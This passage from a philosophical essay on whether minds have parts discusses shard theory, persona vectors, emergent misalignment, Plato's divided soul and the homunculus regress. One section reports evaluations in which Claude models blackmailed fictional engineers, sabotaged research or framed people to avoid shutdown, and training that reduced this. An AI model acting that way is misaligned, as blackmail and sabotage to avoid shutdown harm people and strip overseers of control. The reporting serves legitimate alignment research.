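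The first variation suggests that training strengthened something like the character of a malicious assistant, and that the code mattered mainly as evidence of malice. GPT-4o's earlier training data included many malicious characters, so it could already imitate one in many contexts. The second variation shows that training can also tie the same character to a narrow context.

Other researchers found signs of such characters in the activations. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) used much the same subtraction as the maze researchers. They took a model's average activations when prompted to show a trait, such as malice or flattery, and subtracted its average when prompted to avoid the trait. Adding the resulting "persona vector" made the model show the trait. When further training gave a model the trait by accident, its activations had usually shifted in the same direction. At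 OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o that had a strong effect on emergent misalignment. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore the model's normal behaviour.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied smaller units, individual neurons, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Each neuron they examined adds a fixed pattern to the activations that later layers use, and adds more of it when the neuron is more active. They therefore describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. They also compared models before and after further training, including models with emergent misalignment, and found that the training had reused functions the neurons already had.

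A neuron that pushes in one direction in some contexts partly resembles what Pope and Turner call a shard, but it may contribute to grammar as easily as to a goal. A persona also differs from a shard, because one character can include many values. Nobody has yet shown that a model's values divide naturally into either neurons or personas.

### How far training carries over

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that AI models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to train this behavior out of Claude. The tests put the model in invented situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took one of these actions 22 percent of the time.

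| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens (words or pieces of words) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI declines the bait in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also discussing its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

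Shard theory would predict some of the findings. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat, and the good behaviour learned there did not carry over well to the tests, in which the model acted by itself and used software tools. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to the training chats, the model's behaviour in the tests improved faster, even though the chats never required the tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if some of its good conduct were tied to the name.

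But some of the results in the table are surprising given the theory. The examples of an AI resisting temptation were very close to the tests, yet they helped least. In the advice examples, a human faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, but a small number of these worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples closer to the tests. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit of its behavior.

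A shard theorist can answer that the relevant context is inside the network. Pope and Turner define a circuit's context by the inputs that reach it, which may differ from the situation an observer would describe. An AI can decline to blackmail somebody without considering why blackmail is wrong, and training then strengthens very little that would help elsewhere. The advice examples spell out reasons that also apply when the AI faces the dilemma itself. One experiment supports this reading. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the company's written account of Claude's values, and without the rewriting, misbehaviour rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent.

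Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate examples, so they are only indirect evidence about a theory of reward. Kutasov and colleagues say they have seen similar effects when they used the same prompts and trained with reward.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging about Anthropic's experience, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had more success with specific faults. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times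 larger. But all ten failures already had public benchmarks, and a whole character is much harder to measure.

A difference in expressed values may not mean a difference in underlying ones. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) used 300,000 conversations to measure how Claude's expressed values vary between models and between languages, including on a scale from emotional warmth to rigour. If a model seems warmer in one language, counting the values in its replies can't show whether training in that language strengthened different influences or whether the same value, such as courtesy, is expressed in different words there.

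### Is it more than "a network learned it"?

If shard theory can explain both training whose effects spread to other contexts and training whose effects don't, it may predict only that a network learned something. The Go program AlphaGo also combined learning by prediction with learning from results, and one of its networks estimated how good a position was. That network presumably responded to different features in different positions, but calling each response a shard wouldn't help anyone predict what AlphaGo would do next.

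Pope and Turner reply with an invented claim, that people become timid near tall sunflowers. Their theory rules this out, because nothing in most people's past would have rewarded timidity near sunflowers. The reply is weak, since anyone who thinks behaviour is learned would reject the claim for the same reason.

Shard theory does better against more definite theories of what networks learn. Some researchers have expected a trained system to pursue one goal consistently, or to pursue reward itself. In the maze experiment, the mouse had two goals, the cheese and the corner, and the layout of the maze helped to predict which one it would follow. The experiment could have supported either of the other views instead. The mouse might always have gone for the cheese, or always for the corner, or its choice might have had nothing to do with the layout.

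The theory's more detailed predictions are harder to test. A supporter suggests that children who grow up with reliable adults should be more willing to wait for a second marshmallow, because acting on promises has been rewarded before. That may be true, but a child with a single consistent goal would also wait longer if she had good reason to trust the experimenter. Pope and Turner mention a pigeon experiment that seems to contradict their account of why people stick with failing projects, and add that they may have misapplied the theory. When a reader asked how simple rewards could produce romantic jealousy, Turner answered that he didn't know.

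His candour is welcome, but it points to the main weakness. Without a way to identify shards before seeing the behaviour, a theorist can always explain it afterwards by supposing that there was another shard, or that two contexts were more alike than they seemed. The advice experiment has this problem, because the explanation in terms of shared reasons came after the result. A better test would measure how similar two situations are in a network's activations, predict how far training in one will carry over to the other, and then do the training.

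### Heritable values

Shard theory also seems to conflict with the evidence that people inherit many of their values. Pope and Turner say that human values aren't a complicated set of inborn drives. In 2015, Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined twin studies of 17,804 traits, covering more than 14 million pairs of twins. On average, genetic differences accounted for 49 percent of the variation between people. Other studies have put the figure for political values at about 40 percent, and have found genetic influences on religious belief, moral attitudes and tastes in food.

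Shard theorists argue that the genome can't specify most values directly. The concept of death, for example, is learned, and probably forms in a slightly different arrangement of cells in each brain, so a gene has no fixed place to attach a fear of death. Critics reply that evolution also produced hearts and eyes without having to locate them first. But a heart develops in much the same place in everybody, so the comparison doesn't answer the argument about learned concepts.

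Turner's main reply is that a trait can be heritable without being built in. Mathematical ability is partly heritable, even though the genome doesn't encode algebra. Genes may affect how quickly some part of the brain learns or how its cells first connect, and they could affect values in a similar way. If one child gets twice as much reward from sugar as another, or pays more attention to faces, the two will form different shards in the same household. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences, not how genes have their effect.

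This reply answers the charge that heritable values refute the theory. It is less successful against another finding from the twin studies, that growing up in the same family typically has a negligible effect on how similar people turn out. If rewards shape values, and parents control many of a young child's rewards, siblings should end up more alike than their genes alone would make them. A shard theorist can say that parents treat their children differently, or that children respond differently to the same treatment and soon choose their own company. Both are probably true to some extent, but they give inborn differences a larger role than the story of the baby and the juice suggests.

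A neural network has no genome, so shard theory could still be right about AI systems. The genome's role matters more for Pope's plan to copy the process that gives people their values. If that process relies on many inborn biases in what people notice and enjoy, developers who copied only the learning from reward would leave out part of what makes people care about each other.

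## Does inner conflict show that a mind has parts?

Plato tries to prove that the mind has parts, while Minsky, the subagent writers and the shard theorists mostly propose that it has many and then ask what this would explain. In Book IV of the *Republic*, Socrates asks whether people learn with one part of the soul, get angry with another and desire food and sex with a third, or do each of these with the whole soul. His main evidence for parts is that people are sometimes at odds with themselves.

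### From a thirsty man to three parts

Socrates begins by separating reason from appetite:

1. At any one time, a single thing can't act or be acted on in opposite ways in the same respect and towards the same object.
2. Wanting something and refusing it are opposites, like pulling a thing closer and pushing it away.
3. Thirst, taken by itself, is a desire for drink, and not for good drink or any other particular kind.
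4. Some people are thirsty and yet refuse to drink.
5. So something in the soul of such a person tells them to drink, and something else in it forbids them.

The first premise is the principle of opposites. Socrates adopts it as a hypothesis without proving it, and admits that if it turns out to be false, all the conclusions he has drawn from it will fail too.

The argument needs the premise that thirst is a desire simply for drink. Someone might object that everybody wants good things, so thirst must be a desire for good drink. In that case, a man who learned that the water was foul would stop wanting it, and he would refuse it without inner conflict. Socrates answers that if one side of a relation has a qualification, the other side must have one too. For example, what is greater is greater than something less, and what is much greater is greater than something much less. Likewise, a man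 who is hot as well as thirsty wants a cold drink, but it is the heat that makes him want it cold. Thirst alone is a desire for drink, so it can persist while the man judges that drinking would be bad for him.

Socrates never says why his thirsty man refuses to drink. In his notes to the translation, Paul Shorey suggests the example of Sir Philip Sidney, who passed his cup to a wounded comrade. Whatever the reason, Socrates has so far concluded only that the soul contains two things. To name them, he adds that the forbidding comes from reasoning, while the pull towards drink comes from "affections and diseases".

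Socrates separates spirit from appetite with a story. Leontius was walking up to Athens from its port when he noticed some corpses at the place of execution. He wanted to look but was disgusted with himself. He covered his face for a while, until the desire overpowered him. Then he ran up to the bodies with his eyes wide open, called his eyes wretches and told them to take their fill. Socrates concludes that anger can fight desire as something separate from it.

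Glaucon argues that spirit is distinct from reason, even though it usually takes reason's side, because children are full of rage from birth, while most of them come to reason late and some never do. Socrates adds that the same is true of animals, and quotes Homer's line about Odysseus striking his chest and scolding his own heart. The point about children relies on cases where anger is present without reason, and doesn't use the principle of opposites. Such cases are a different kind of evidence from conflict, and arguably a better one.

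Plato doesn't say what Leontius's reason thought of looking at the corpses. According to some scholars, including Gabriela Carone, nobody in the *Republic* acts against what they currently judge to be best, because a strong desire changes the judgement first. Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, argues that this can't have happened to Leontius. His anger resisted throughout, so if his reason had approved of looking, even briefly, the two would have disagreed. Socrates could then have used that disagreement to prove that spirit and reason differ, and would not have needed the example of children.

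This matters because the principle applies only to opposites that occur at the same time. If Bobonich is right, Plato meant Leontius to condemn the act while doing it, which would be a counterexample to the Stoic view that a divided mind is only alternating quickly. But a story can't establish that the desire and the disgust were simultaneous, because a man whose mind alternated quickly enough would describe the experience the same way.

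### An archer's hands or a spinning top

Socrates tests the principle on two apparent exceptions. One is a man who stands still while moving his hands and head. Socrates says the man isn't both at rest and in motion, because one part of him is at rest and another is moving. McAleer gives the similar example of a person with one hand in hot water and the other in cold.

The other exception is a top that spins with its peg fixed in one spot, so that the whole top seems to be both moving and at rest. Socrates answers that the top is at rest with respect to its axis, because it doesn't lean, and moving with respect to its circumference. If it starts to lean as it spins, it is not at rest in any way.

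The man's feet and hands are separate parts of him, but the axis of a top is only a line through it, not a part that could be removed. So one thing can sometimes have opposite properties under two descriptions, and a critic can say that the thirsty man is like the top. On that view, a single mind is drawn to the water because drinking would relieve his thirst, and rejects it because drinking would make him ill.

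Scholars disagree about which comparison Plato intended. Brown, in *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic*, describes a standard reading on which resting with one part and moving with another is one way of resting in one respect and moving in another. On this reading, the soul can be one thing with several parts. Stalley, Bobonich and Lorenz object that Socrates talks about respects only when he discusses the top. He says of the man that one thing rests and another moves, which makes two subjects rather than one subject with two respects. If the soul is like that, it seems to be three things that happen to share a body. Shields instead treats the soul as simple, with parts that are only conceptual.

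Brown points out that when Socrates reaches the example of the thirsty man, he changes his wording to say that a thing can't do opposites "by the same thing of itself". This allows one soul to want the drink with one part and refuse it with another. His next example is an archer, who pushes the bow away with one hand and pulls it towards him with the other. Brown also notes that Socrates had sorted mental activities into kinds before asking whether they have different sources in us, so a merely conceptual division wouldn't answer that question.

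This is a convincing account of what Plato meant, but it doesn't show that he was right. Mentioning parts in the principle doesn't prove that the thirsty man is like the archer rather than the top.

The premise that wanting and refusing are opposites is also weaker than it looks. The fact that nobody can both drink and not drink at the same moment doesn't show that nobody can want to do both. One baker can promise his last loaf to two customers, even though he can't keep both promises.

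Plato would say that desire is more like a pull than a promise. But a single thing can be pulled in opposite directions. Gravity pulls a hanging lamp down while its chain pulls it up, so two causes act on one lamp. Similarly, the thirsty man's conflict gives some reason to think that more than one cause is acting on him, but those causes might be the sight of the water and the memory of a doctor's warning rather than two lasting parts of his soul.

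### Hunger against thirst

If every conflict reveals a new part, the mind may have far too many parts. Suppose a shipwrecked sailor has nothing to eat but salted fish. His hunger makes him want to eat it and his thirst seems to make him want to avoid it, so hunger and thirst would have to be separate parts.

Plato can reply that thirst is only a desire for drink, not a desire to avoid fish. The sailor avoids the fish because he has worked out that salt will make him thirstier, so the conflict is again between reason and appetite.

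A hungry passenger who is also seasick is harder to explain. The smell of dinner attracts and repels her at once, and neither response comes from reasoning. Plato's account of the democratic man raises the same problem, because his thrifty desires conflict with his expensive ones and both belong to appetite. Appetite should therefore divide in two, by the principle of opposites. Reason might divide as well, in a judge who feels the force of the arguments on both sides.

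Brown notes that interpreters have proposed several ways to treat appetite as a single part. He also quotes Plato's remark that the just man harmonises his three parts "and any others there may be in between", so Plato may have been willing to accept more than three. Extra parts would be consistent with Plato's claim that the soul is divided, but the soul would then no longer match a city of exactly three classes.

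Plato's student Aristotle made a broader version of the objection in *On the Soul*, where he writes that "in a sense there is an infinity of parts". If different powers make different parts, he says, there must be parts for nutrition, perception, imagination and desire, and these differ from each other more than Plato's spirit and appetite do. Aristotle also thinks that desire belongs together, whereas Plato's division spreads it across all three parts, since wishing belongs to reason, rage to spirit and craving to appetite.

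Aristotle says that inner conflict occurs only in creatures with a sense of time, because they can see reason to hold back for the sake of the future while desiring what is in front of them. He thinks many desires can move an animal even though it has only one faculty of desire. On this account, the seasick passenger doesn't need two faculties of desire, any more than someone who sees a red apple and a green one needs two faculties of sight.

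A defender of Plato can reply that only some kinds of opposition show that the mind has parts. The text gives some support for this, since Socrates distinguishes reason from appetite partly by their origins. A thirsty person's refusal to drink comes from calculation, and the desire to drink doesn't. Two cravings have the same kind of origin, so they can conflict without belonging to separate parts.

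This reply keeps the number of parts small, but it weakens the argument from conflict. The principle of opposites is supposed to apply to everything, including tops and archers. If one appetite can both want and reject the same dinner, then one soul could presumably both want and reject the same drink, and the thirsty man no longer shows that the soul has parts. Otherwise, the passenger has at least two appetites. The difference between calculating and craving may justify separating reason from appetite, but it would do so equally well in a person who never felt any conflict.

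Aristotle also needed a way to limit the number of parts, since he recognised many more powers than Plato did. Corcilius and Gregorić (2010), in *Separability vs. Difference*, ask whether he would have to count a capacity for twiddling one's thumbs as a part. They argue that he wouldn't, because he required a part to be separable from the others in some way as well as different from them. Some of his evidence came from plants and insects. Plants feed and grow without perceiving, so nutrition can exist without perception. But when someone cuts certain insects in two, each half still perceives and moves, and Aristotle infers that each half also has desires. The cut therefore doesn't separate perception from desire.

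### Any number of subagents from the same behaviour

The modern version of the objection is a theorem that doesn't require any conflict. Lee and colleagues treat an agent as a list of outcomes with probabilities. They prove that any such agent is the logarithmic pool of any number of subagents greater than one, and that the subagents can all differ from one another and from the whole. The only conditions are that the list is finite, every outcome has a nonzero probability, and at least two of the subagents have nonzero weight.

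The proof shows how to split an agent into ten subagents, for example, by making up nine almost at random and then calculating a tenth that corrects for the others. With two subagents of equal weight, the second one's probabilities come from squaring each of the whole agent's probabilities, dividing by the first subagent's probability for the same outcome, and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

As an invented example, suppose that a thirsty man at a doubtful well drinks with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.3 and walks away with probability 0.2. Let the made-up subagent have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Squaring and dividing gives

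0.25 / 0.6 ≈ 0.417, 0.09 / 0.2 = 0.45, 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2

These add up to about 1.067, and dividing each by that total gives the other subagent's probabilities, which are about 0.391, 0.422 and 0.188. As a check, multiplying the two subagents' probabilities for each outcome and taking the square root gives about 0.484, 0.290 and 0.194, which rescale to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Starting from a different subagent, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the same method gives a very different partner.

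| | Drinks | Waits | Walks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man's behaviour | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Mild disagreement: one subagent | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mild disagreement: its partner | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.188 |
| Sharp disagreement: one subagent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Sharp disagreement: its partner | 0.708 | 0.255 | 0.038 |

In the mild case, one subagent prefers to drink and the other slightly prefers to wait. In the sharp case, one mostly wants to leave and the other is desperate for water. Both pairs produce the same behaviour. A man with no subagents who simply had these probabilities would also behave this way, so his behaviour at the well doesn't show how many parts he has, or even whether he is in conflict.

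Lee and colleagues are most interested in splits that leave every subagent better off than it would be alone. Neither pair in the table meets this condition, since all four subagents lose by pooling. The condition rules out many splits, but it can't identify a true one. If one pair meets it, infinitely many others do too, because both subagents will still gain after someone changes one very slightly and recalculates the other.

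Plato has a partial defence because he also assumed that the thirsty man wants to drink while he is refusing, and a list of probabilities for actions leaves that desire out. The theorem is a bigger problem for anyone who infers subagents from choices alone, but it doesn't show that such subagents are never real. A committee with two actual members would have a pooled distribution too, and by the theorem that distribution could also come from endless imaginary sets of members.

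### Altering one cause at a time

A researcher would have to interfere with the subagents to tell the true set from the imaginary ones. Suppose the researcher could switch off one cause of the man's behaviour at the well and leave everything else alone. Depending on which subagent is left, he should drink either 60 percent or about 39 percent of the time if he has the mildly disagreeing subagents, and either 20 percent or about 71 percent if he has the sharply disagreeing ones.

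A stronger test would be to switch off each cause in turn, measure what the man does under the other, and then predict his ordinary behaviour by combining the two results. The prediction would probably fail if his behaviour didn't come from two separable causes, whereas almost any behaviour can be described as the product of two causes.

Plato's remark about children is an early but incomplete test of this kind. It describes anger operating without reason, but it doesn't show that reason can operate without anger, or that all the appetites belong together. Galen's experiments on animals' nerves came closer to a complete test.

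Separate causes are not enough to support a political model, however. An injury can destroy someone's colour vision and spare their hearing, but colour vision has no goals. A researcher would also have to show that the separate cause pursues a goal, for instance by finding that it still pushes towards the same result when the usual route is blocked.

The objection that a mind would have too many parts does little to weaken Minsky's theory, because he expected a mind to have a great many. Once programmed, his agents are also easy to alter separately. If a programmer deleted Grasp from the block-building machine, the arm should still reach for the block but fail to pick it up. That would show that the program has parts, but not that a child's mind does. His account of the water jars suggests a test for children. An older child who lost only the manager Appearance should presumably go back to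 saying that the tall jar holds more. But nobody can run this test, because nobody has found such a manager in a child's brain.

Subagent models are more open to this objection, since some of them start from choices. But someone who altered the pizza committee could distinguish it from a single agent that is reluctant to give things up. Without its mushroom member, the committee would trade mushroom for pepperoni but never pepperoni for mushroom, whereas a single agent that lost its reluctance might trade in either direction.

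Sotala's account of protectors could also be tested. If therapy calmed the protector that makes Eric say yes to everyone, the later protectors that keep him away from people and exhaust him should have less to do, and he should start seeing people again without further treatment. But many treatments that improved his mood would have the same result, so the therapist would need to predict which habits would change and which wouldn't.

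Shard theorists have the best evidence of this kind, though only from a small neural network. In the maze experiment, researchers weakened the mouse's pursuit of cheese without weakening its tendency to head for the corner. It is much harder to test for shards in people, because no one can yet remove a single desire, such as an adult's fondness for juice, and check whether the person's other desires are unchanged.

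## Are the parts little minds?

Even if a researcher found a separate cause of someone's behaviour and showed that it pursues its own goal, they would still have to explain how it does so. If they say that this part thinks and chooses as a person would, they have explained one person by putting a smaller one inside. Philosophers call the smaller one a homunculus, Latin for "little man".

### The regress

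The homunculus regress is the objection that such a theory leads to an endless series of inner minds:

1. A person has some ability that needs explaining, such as choosing between two things she wants.
2. A theory explains it by saying that a part of her has the same ability.
3. Anything that has the ability needs the same kind of explanation as the person did.
4. So the part must contain a smaller part with the ability, that part must contain another, and so on without end.
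5. The series never explains the ability, because everything in it already has the ability.

Step 4 is the complaint that the explanation never ends. Step 5 is the separate complaint that it explains nothing, which could be true even if the explanation did end.

Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, imagines surgeons finding clever little men inside somebody's head. The discovery would explain a good deal about him, such as why he doesn't walk into walls, but not what seeing is, because the little men can see too. Similarly, an animal might digest its food because a parasite in its gut can digest it, but that wouldn't explain what digestion is.

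On this account, the length of the series doesn't matter much. A theorist could end it by declaring that the third little man simply sees, but seeing would be as mysterious as before. And some endless series are harmless, since a line can be halved forever without making length mysterious.

### Why Plato is exposed

*Speaking with the Same Voice as Reason* (Kamtekar, 2006) traces complaints about Plato's person-like parts back to 1865, when the historian George Grote called them a "poetical or rhetorical metaphor". Julia Annas later argued that such parts lead to a regress, because Plato introduces them to explain behaviour that shows a person isn't a real unity, but then describes each part as if it were a whole person. Terence Irwin adds that if appetite makes choices as a reasonable person does, it presumably needs a reason, spirit and appetite of its own.

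The regress begins only when a part is about as capable as the person it is supposed to explain. The worry that hunger and thirst would be separate parts is a different one. If appetite divides into a dozen cravings, the division can stop there, because thirst is much simpler than a person.

Some of Plato's parts of the soul are very capable. In a temperate person, appetite shares the belief that reason should rule, which it could hardly do without understanding that belief. Besides calculating, reason loves truth and wants what is good for the whole soul. Plato even pictures reason as a man inside the man, living alongside a lion (spirit) and a many-headed beast (appetite). If the inner man is like other men, he should have a lion and a beast inside him too.

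Plato could avoid the problem if describing the parts as agents is only a manner of speaking. Brown notes that when Plato ascribes an action or attitude to one part, he also ascribes it to the whole soul. Price (2008), in *Are Plato's Soul-Parts Psychological Subjects?*, suggests that a part is where a group of related desires and beliefs belongs. When a man is thirsty, the man himself wants to drink, and appetite is only where the thirst belongs. Shields goes further and treats the parts as aspects of the soul, in the way that being a museum is an aspect of the Louvre. *Departed Souls?* objects that Plato's example of a spinning top doesn't support this, since the top's edge can move while its centre rests only because the two are in different places.

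Kamtekar separates dividing the soul from describing its parts as people. The division helps explain why someone acts against his own judgement, or why one man lives for honour and another for money. Making the parts person-like adds nothing to these explanations, and Kamtekar thinks Plato did it to help his readers change themselves. This defence works for conflict between appetite and reason, but not for temperance, which Plato explains by an agreement among the parts. To agree, appetite has to be more than a pull against reason.

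### How much can appetite do?

Plato calls appetite the money-loving part because money is the best means of satisfying its desires. Bobonich takes this to show that appetite can reason from means to ends. Hendrik Lorenz disagrees, noting that Plato calls appetite "unreasoning" and never says that appetite itself recognises money as a means. Lorenz suggests that appetite becomes attached to money directly, through stories children hear in praise of money. Bobonich replies that children also hear stories in praise of justice, but far fewer come to crave it. Stories also wouldn't explain a craving to cheat on one's taxes, since nobody praises cheating, though it saves money.

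Another suggestion is that appetite associates money with the pleasures that follow it. Price asks why people would then come to love having money rather than having spent it, since spending is closer to the pleasure.

Lorenz's own example of a smoker is harder for him to explain. She has decided to give up but finds herself wanting to go to the shop for cigarettes. Her reason opposes smoking, so the desire to go can't belong to reason. It can't belong to appetite either if appetite can't connect means with ends. Lorenz answers that appetite wants only to smoke, and that a picture of the whole sequence, from going to the shop to lighting up, guides her there. Bobonich objects that she may also remember flying across the country and buying cigarettes at an airport. An appetite with no idea of means would have no reason to prefer the shop round the corner. It also couldn't make her drive to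 the shop for the first time on hearing that it was about to close.

Bobonich thinks appetite also has a simple conception of its own good. Plato criticises the oligarchic man for holding down his bad desires by force and fear, instead of persuading them that it is better not to act. Charles Kahn replies that the oligarch never tries persuasion, so the passage doesn't show that it would work. But the criticism would be pointless if nobody could persuade an appetite.

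The persuasion Bobonich has in mind can be quite modest. If reason discovers that a loaf of bread is spoiled, appetite can adopt this belief and stop wanting that loaf, though it still wants bread. Appetite's idea of the good is modest too. It finds things good because they are pleasant, and it doesn't need to rank every option.

Jessica Moss argues that appetite and spirit can't question appearances of any kind, including the appearance that something is pleasant or honourable. She draws on Book X, where Plato says that a stick half in water still looks bent to someone who has worked out that it is straight, and that a lower part of the soul believes what it sees. Bobonich objects that if the lower parts believed every appearance, Greek soldiers would lose their fear of a distant Persian army, because from far away the Persians look as small as ants. Yet Moss also credits appetite with a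 richer thought than Bobonich allows it, the judgment that pleasure is "fine and good".

On Lorenz's reading, appetite is less vulnerable to the regress, but it is hard to see how something so simple could do everything Plato describes. Bobonich's reading fits the passages on money and persuasion better, but it requires a part that has beliefs, makes plans and knows roughly what it likes. Such a part may be too complex, depending on how simple a part has to be.

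### Stupider and stupider

In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) returns to a reply he first gave in the 1970s, based on how AI programmers worked. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the job among imaginary specialists, such as one that remembers and one that evaluates. These are homunculi, but each has a narrower job than the whole program. The programmer then replaces each specialist with a team of less clever ones, and repeats this until the only jobs left are as simple as picking the larger of two numbers, when the clerk doing each job "can be replaced by a machine".

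The last step is easy to check. In binary, the notation computers use, 6 is 0110 and 5 is 0101. To find the larger number, a circuit can compare the digits from the left until two differ, here in the third place. The number with a 1 there is larger. The circuit only has to detect whether two digits match, which a few switches can do without understanding numbers.

This answers both complaints. The series ends, and each step explains something because the parts can do less than the whole. In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor states the conditions more exactly. The parts' abilities must be different from and simpler than the ability they explain, and the division must continue until no part needs any intelligence.

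By this test, reason is a bigger problem for Plato than appetite. Appetite is simpler than a person, since even on Bobonich's reading it can't do mathematics or philosophy and cares only about itself. But reason judges what is best for the whole soul and wants to bring it about, which is most of what a theory of deciding has to explain. Kamtekar also points out that in Book X the false appearance seems to occur to the rational part itself, after it has measured the object correctly. The principle of opposites would then divide reason too. Plato says a great deal about what reason wants, but he doesn't say what simpler things it is made of.

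Dennett later decided that he had ended his series of ever simpler agents too early. In his original version, the series ended roughly at the neuron, which he took to be simple enough for a machine to replace. By 2008 he believed that neurons compete for energy and raw materials, and that those that connect more effectively with others win. In a 2017 book he placed the real automata inside the neuron, among its proteins.

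Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, think this revision causes trouble. Psychologists divide memory into jobs such as storing and retrieving, then look for the parts of the brain that do them. If neurons are agents competing for energy, the groups they form may not correspond to these jobs, so the parts found by working down from the person may never match those found by working up from the cell. This wouldn't restart the regress, since a cell competing for energy is nothing like a small person. But it could leave a gap in the middle of Dennett's explanation, which needs a continuous series of steps from the person to the cell.

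### Which modern models pass?

Minsky designed his agents to pass this test, and his rule for breaking up complicated parts is very close to Dennett's. But in *Intuition Pumps*, Brockman (1996) quotes Minsky calling Dennett "our best current philosopher" and adding that Dennett doesn't understand the society-of-mind theory.

Builder passes easily because it only switches on other processes, but some of those processes are much more complicated. Find has to recognise a block in poor light and avoid choosing the one that is holding up the tower. Until somebody explains how it does this, Find could still contain a little mind.

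The members of Wentworth's pizza committee are also simple, but only because the example has just four pizzas, so a pepperoni detector could do one member's job. A full utility function covers everything that could happen, and an agent that acts on one must also predict the results of its actions. Dividing a person into several such agents may explain why she refuses certain trades, because no member has her pattern of preferences. But it doesn't explain how anything can want or predict, so the model fails Dennett's test until a theorist builds the members from simpler parts.

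Sotala's robot is built from simpler parts, because learned fears and a weighted random draw determine much of what it does. The regress is a bigger problem for the parts that clients talk to in therapy, because a part that understands and answers a question can do much of what a person can. Sotala suggests that talking works by bringing an old memory into the workspace, which would reduce the problem because the part wouldn't have to follow an argument. A defender of Plato could similarly say that, with the spoiled bread, reason might change what appetite wants by changing what appetite notices.

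Ngo expects his coalitions to end in subagents with very simple jobs, so he accepts something like Dennett's condition. A theorist who expects to find agents at every scale could reject it. Figdor argues that there is nothing wrong in general with explaining what something does by parts that do the same. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate. Physicists have equations for rotation that apply to planets, ballerinas and atomic nuclei, so finding rotation at a lower level doesn't leave them with a mystery.

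Figdor thinks psychologists are acquiring similar equations. One example is the drift-diffusion model, which describes a choice between two options as evidence building up until it reaches one of two thresholds. If the same equations described a person and a group of her neurons, a theorist could have a reason to say that both make decisions.

This is a good reply to the complaint that the series never ends. Answering the other complaint still requires a definition of an agent that doesn't mention the agents inside it. Lee and colleagues offer a start by representing a whole and its parts in the same way, using the probabilities of different outcomes. By their theorem, a theorist could keep splitting agents forever, which is no more of a problem than endlessly halving a line. But a die also has outcomes with probabilities, so the mathematics doesn't yet distinguish something that wants an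 outcome from something that merely tends to produce it.

Shards pass the test if they are circuits. The baby's first reach for the juice is a reflex, and the channels that marked the cheese in the maze network are grids of numbers. The test is harder for shards that plan. In the law school example, the student's values lead her to turn down a place because of what success there would do to her character. A shard that could foresee this by itself would need much of the intelligence that the theory is supposed to explain.

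Pope and Turner can avoid this by having all the shards share one model of the world, so that a shard only has to favour or oppose plans made elsewhere in the mind. The shards then stay simple, but whatever makes the plans needs its own explanation. The story of the baby who learns to move so that a pouch comes into view explains only the simplest kind of planning.

### Can a citizen be that simple?

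If theorists keep dividing the mind until its parts have no desires, a critic can say that they have replaced Plato's citizens with simple mechanisms. Their theory would escape the regress, but it would no longer be a political model of mind.

The critic is asking for too much, because a political model needs parts with goals at only one level. Athenian politics required citizens with goals, but it didn't require their organs to have goals too. Similarly, one of Minsky's difference-engines has a goal in a minimal sense and can interfere with another, but the device inside it that compares the present situation with the goal has no goal of its own. The criticism is fair only against models whose parts have no goals at any level, such as Selfridge's demons or a hypothetical mind made entirely of reflex-like shards.

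Dennett's account of neurons suggests that even a mindless part can have something at stake. Neurons have to compete for what they need, whereas a computer powers all its circuits, so none risks going without. He still calls neurons robots, and says that if single neurons are conscious, "then so is athlete's foot". But neurons don't love honour, and the competition among them may not correspond to any struggle between spirit and appetite.

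Simple parts can therefore block, suppress or help one another, but it is much less clear that they could agree on which should rule. In the *Laws*, a late dialogue, Plato compares the soul to a puppet on cords, including the golden cord of calculation. According to Kamtekar, Bobonich takes this as evidence that Plato had given up person-like parts. Cords can pull against each other, but they can't be persuaded. Yet Plato tells people to pull along with the golden cord, which reintroduces someone who has to choose a side, and the puppet image doesn't explain how they choose.

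## Does a whole take its character from its parts?

Socrates says that cities such as those of the Thracians are spirited only because their people are (435e). Bernard Williams argued in a 1973 paper that Plato can't hold this view and describe a just city without contradicting himself. His argument is relevant beyond Plato because anyone who explains a mind by its parts has to decide which qualities the whole gets from them.

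### Angry sailors and large sailors

Williams gave the name "whole-part rule" to Plato's claim that a city has a quality if and only if its people have it. The rule holds for some qualities but not others. A crowd of angry sailors is an angry crowd, but a crowd of large sailors may be a small crowd, to use an example from the University of Vermont's course notes *Bernard Williams on "The analogy of city and soul in the Republic"*. Plato knew there were exceptions. When Adeimantus complains that the rulers, who own nothing, won't be very happy, Socrates answers that he wants the whole city to be happy rather than any one group in it.

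If the whole-part rule applies to justice as it does to anger, we can't learn about the soul by studying the city. To find out whether a city was just, we would have to check whether its people were, and for that we would already need to know what a just person is like.

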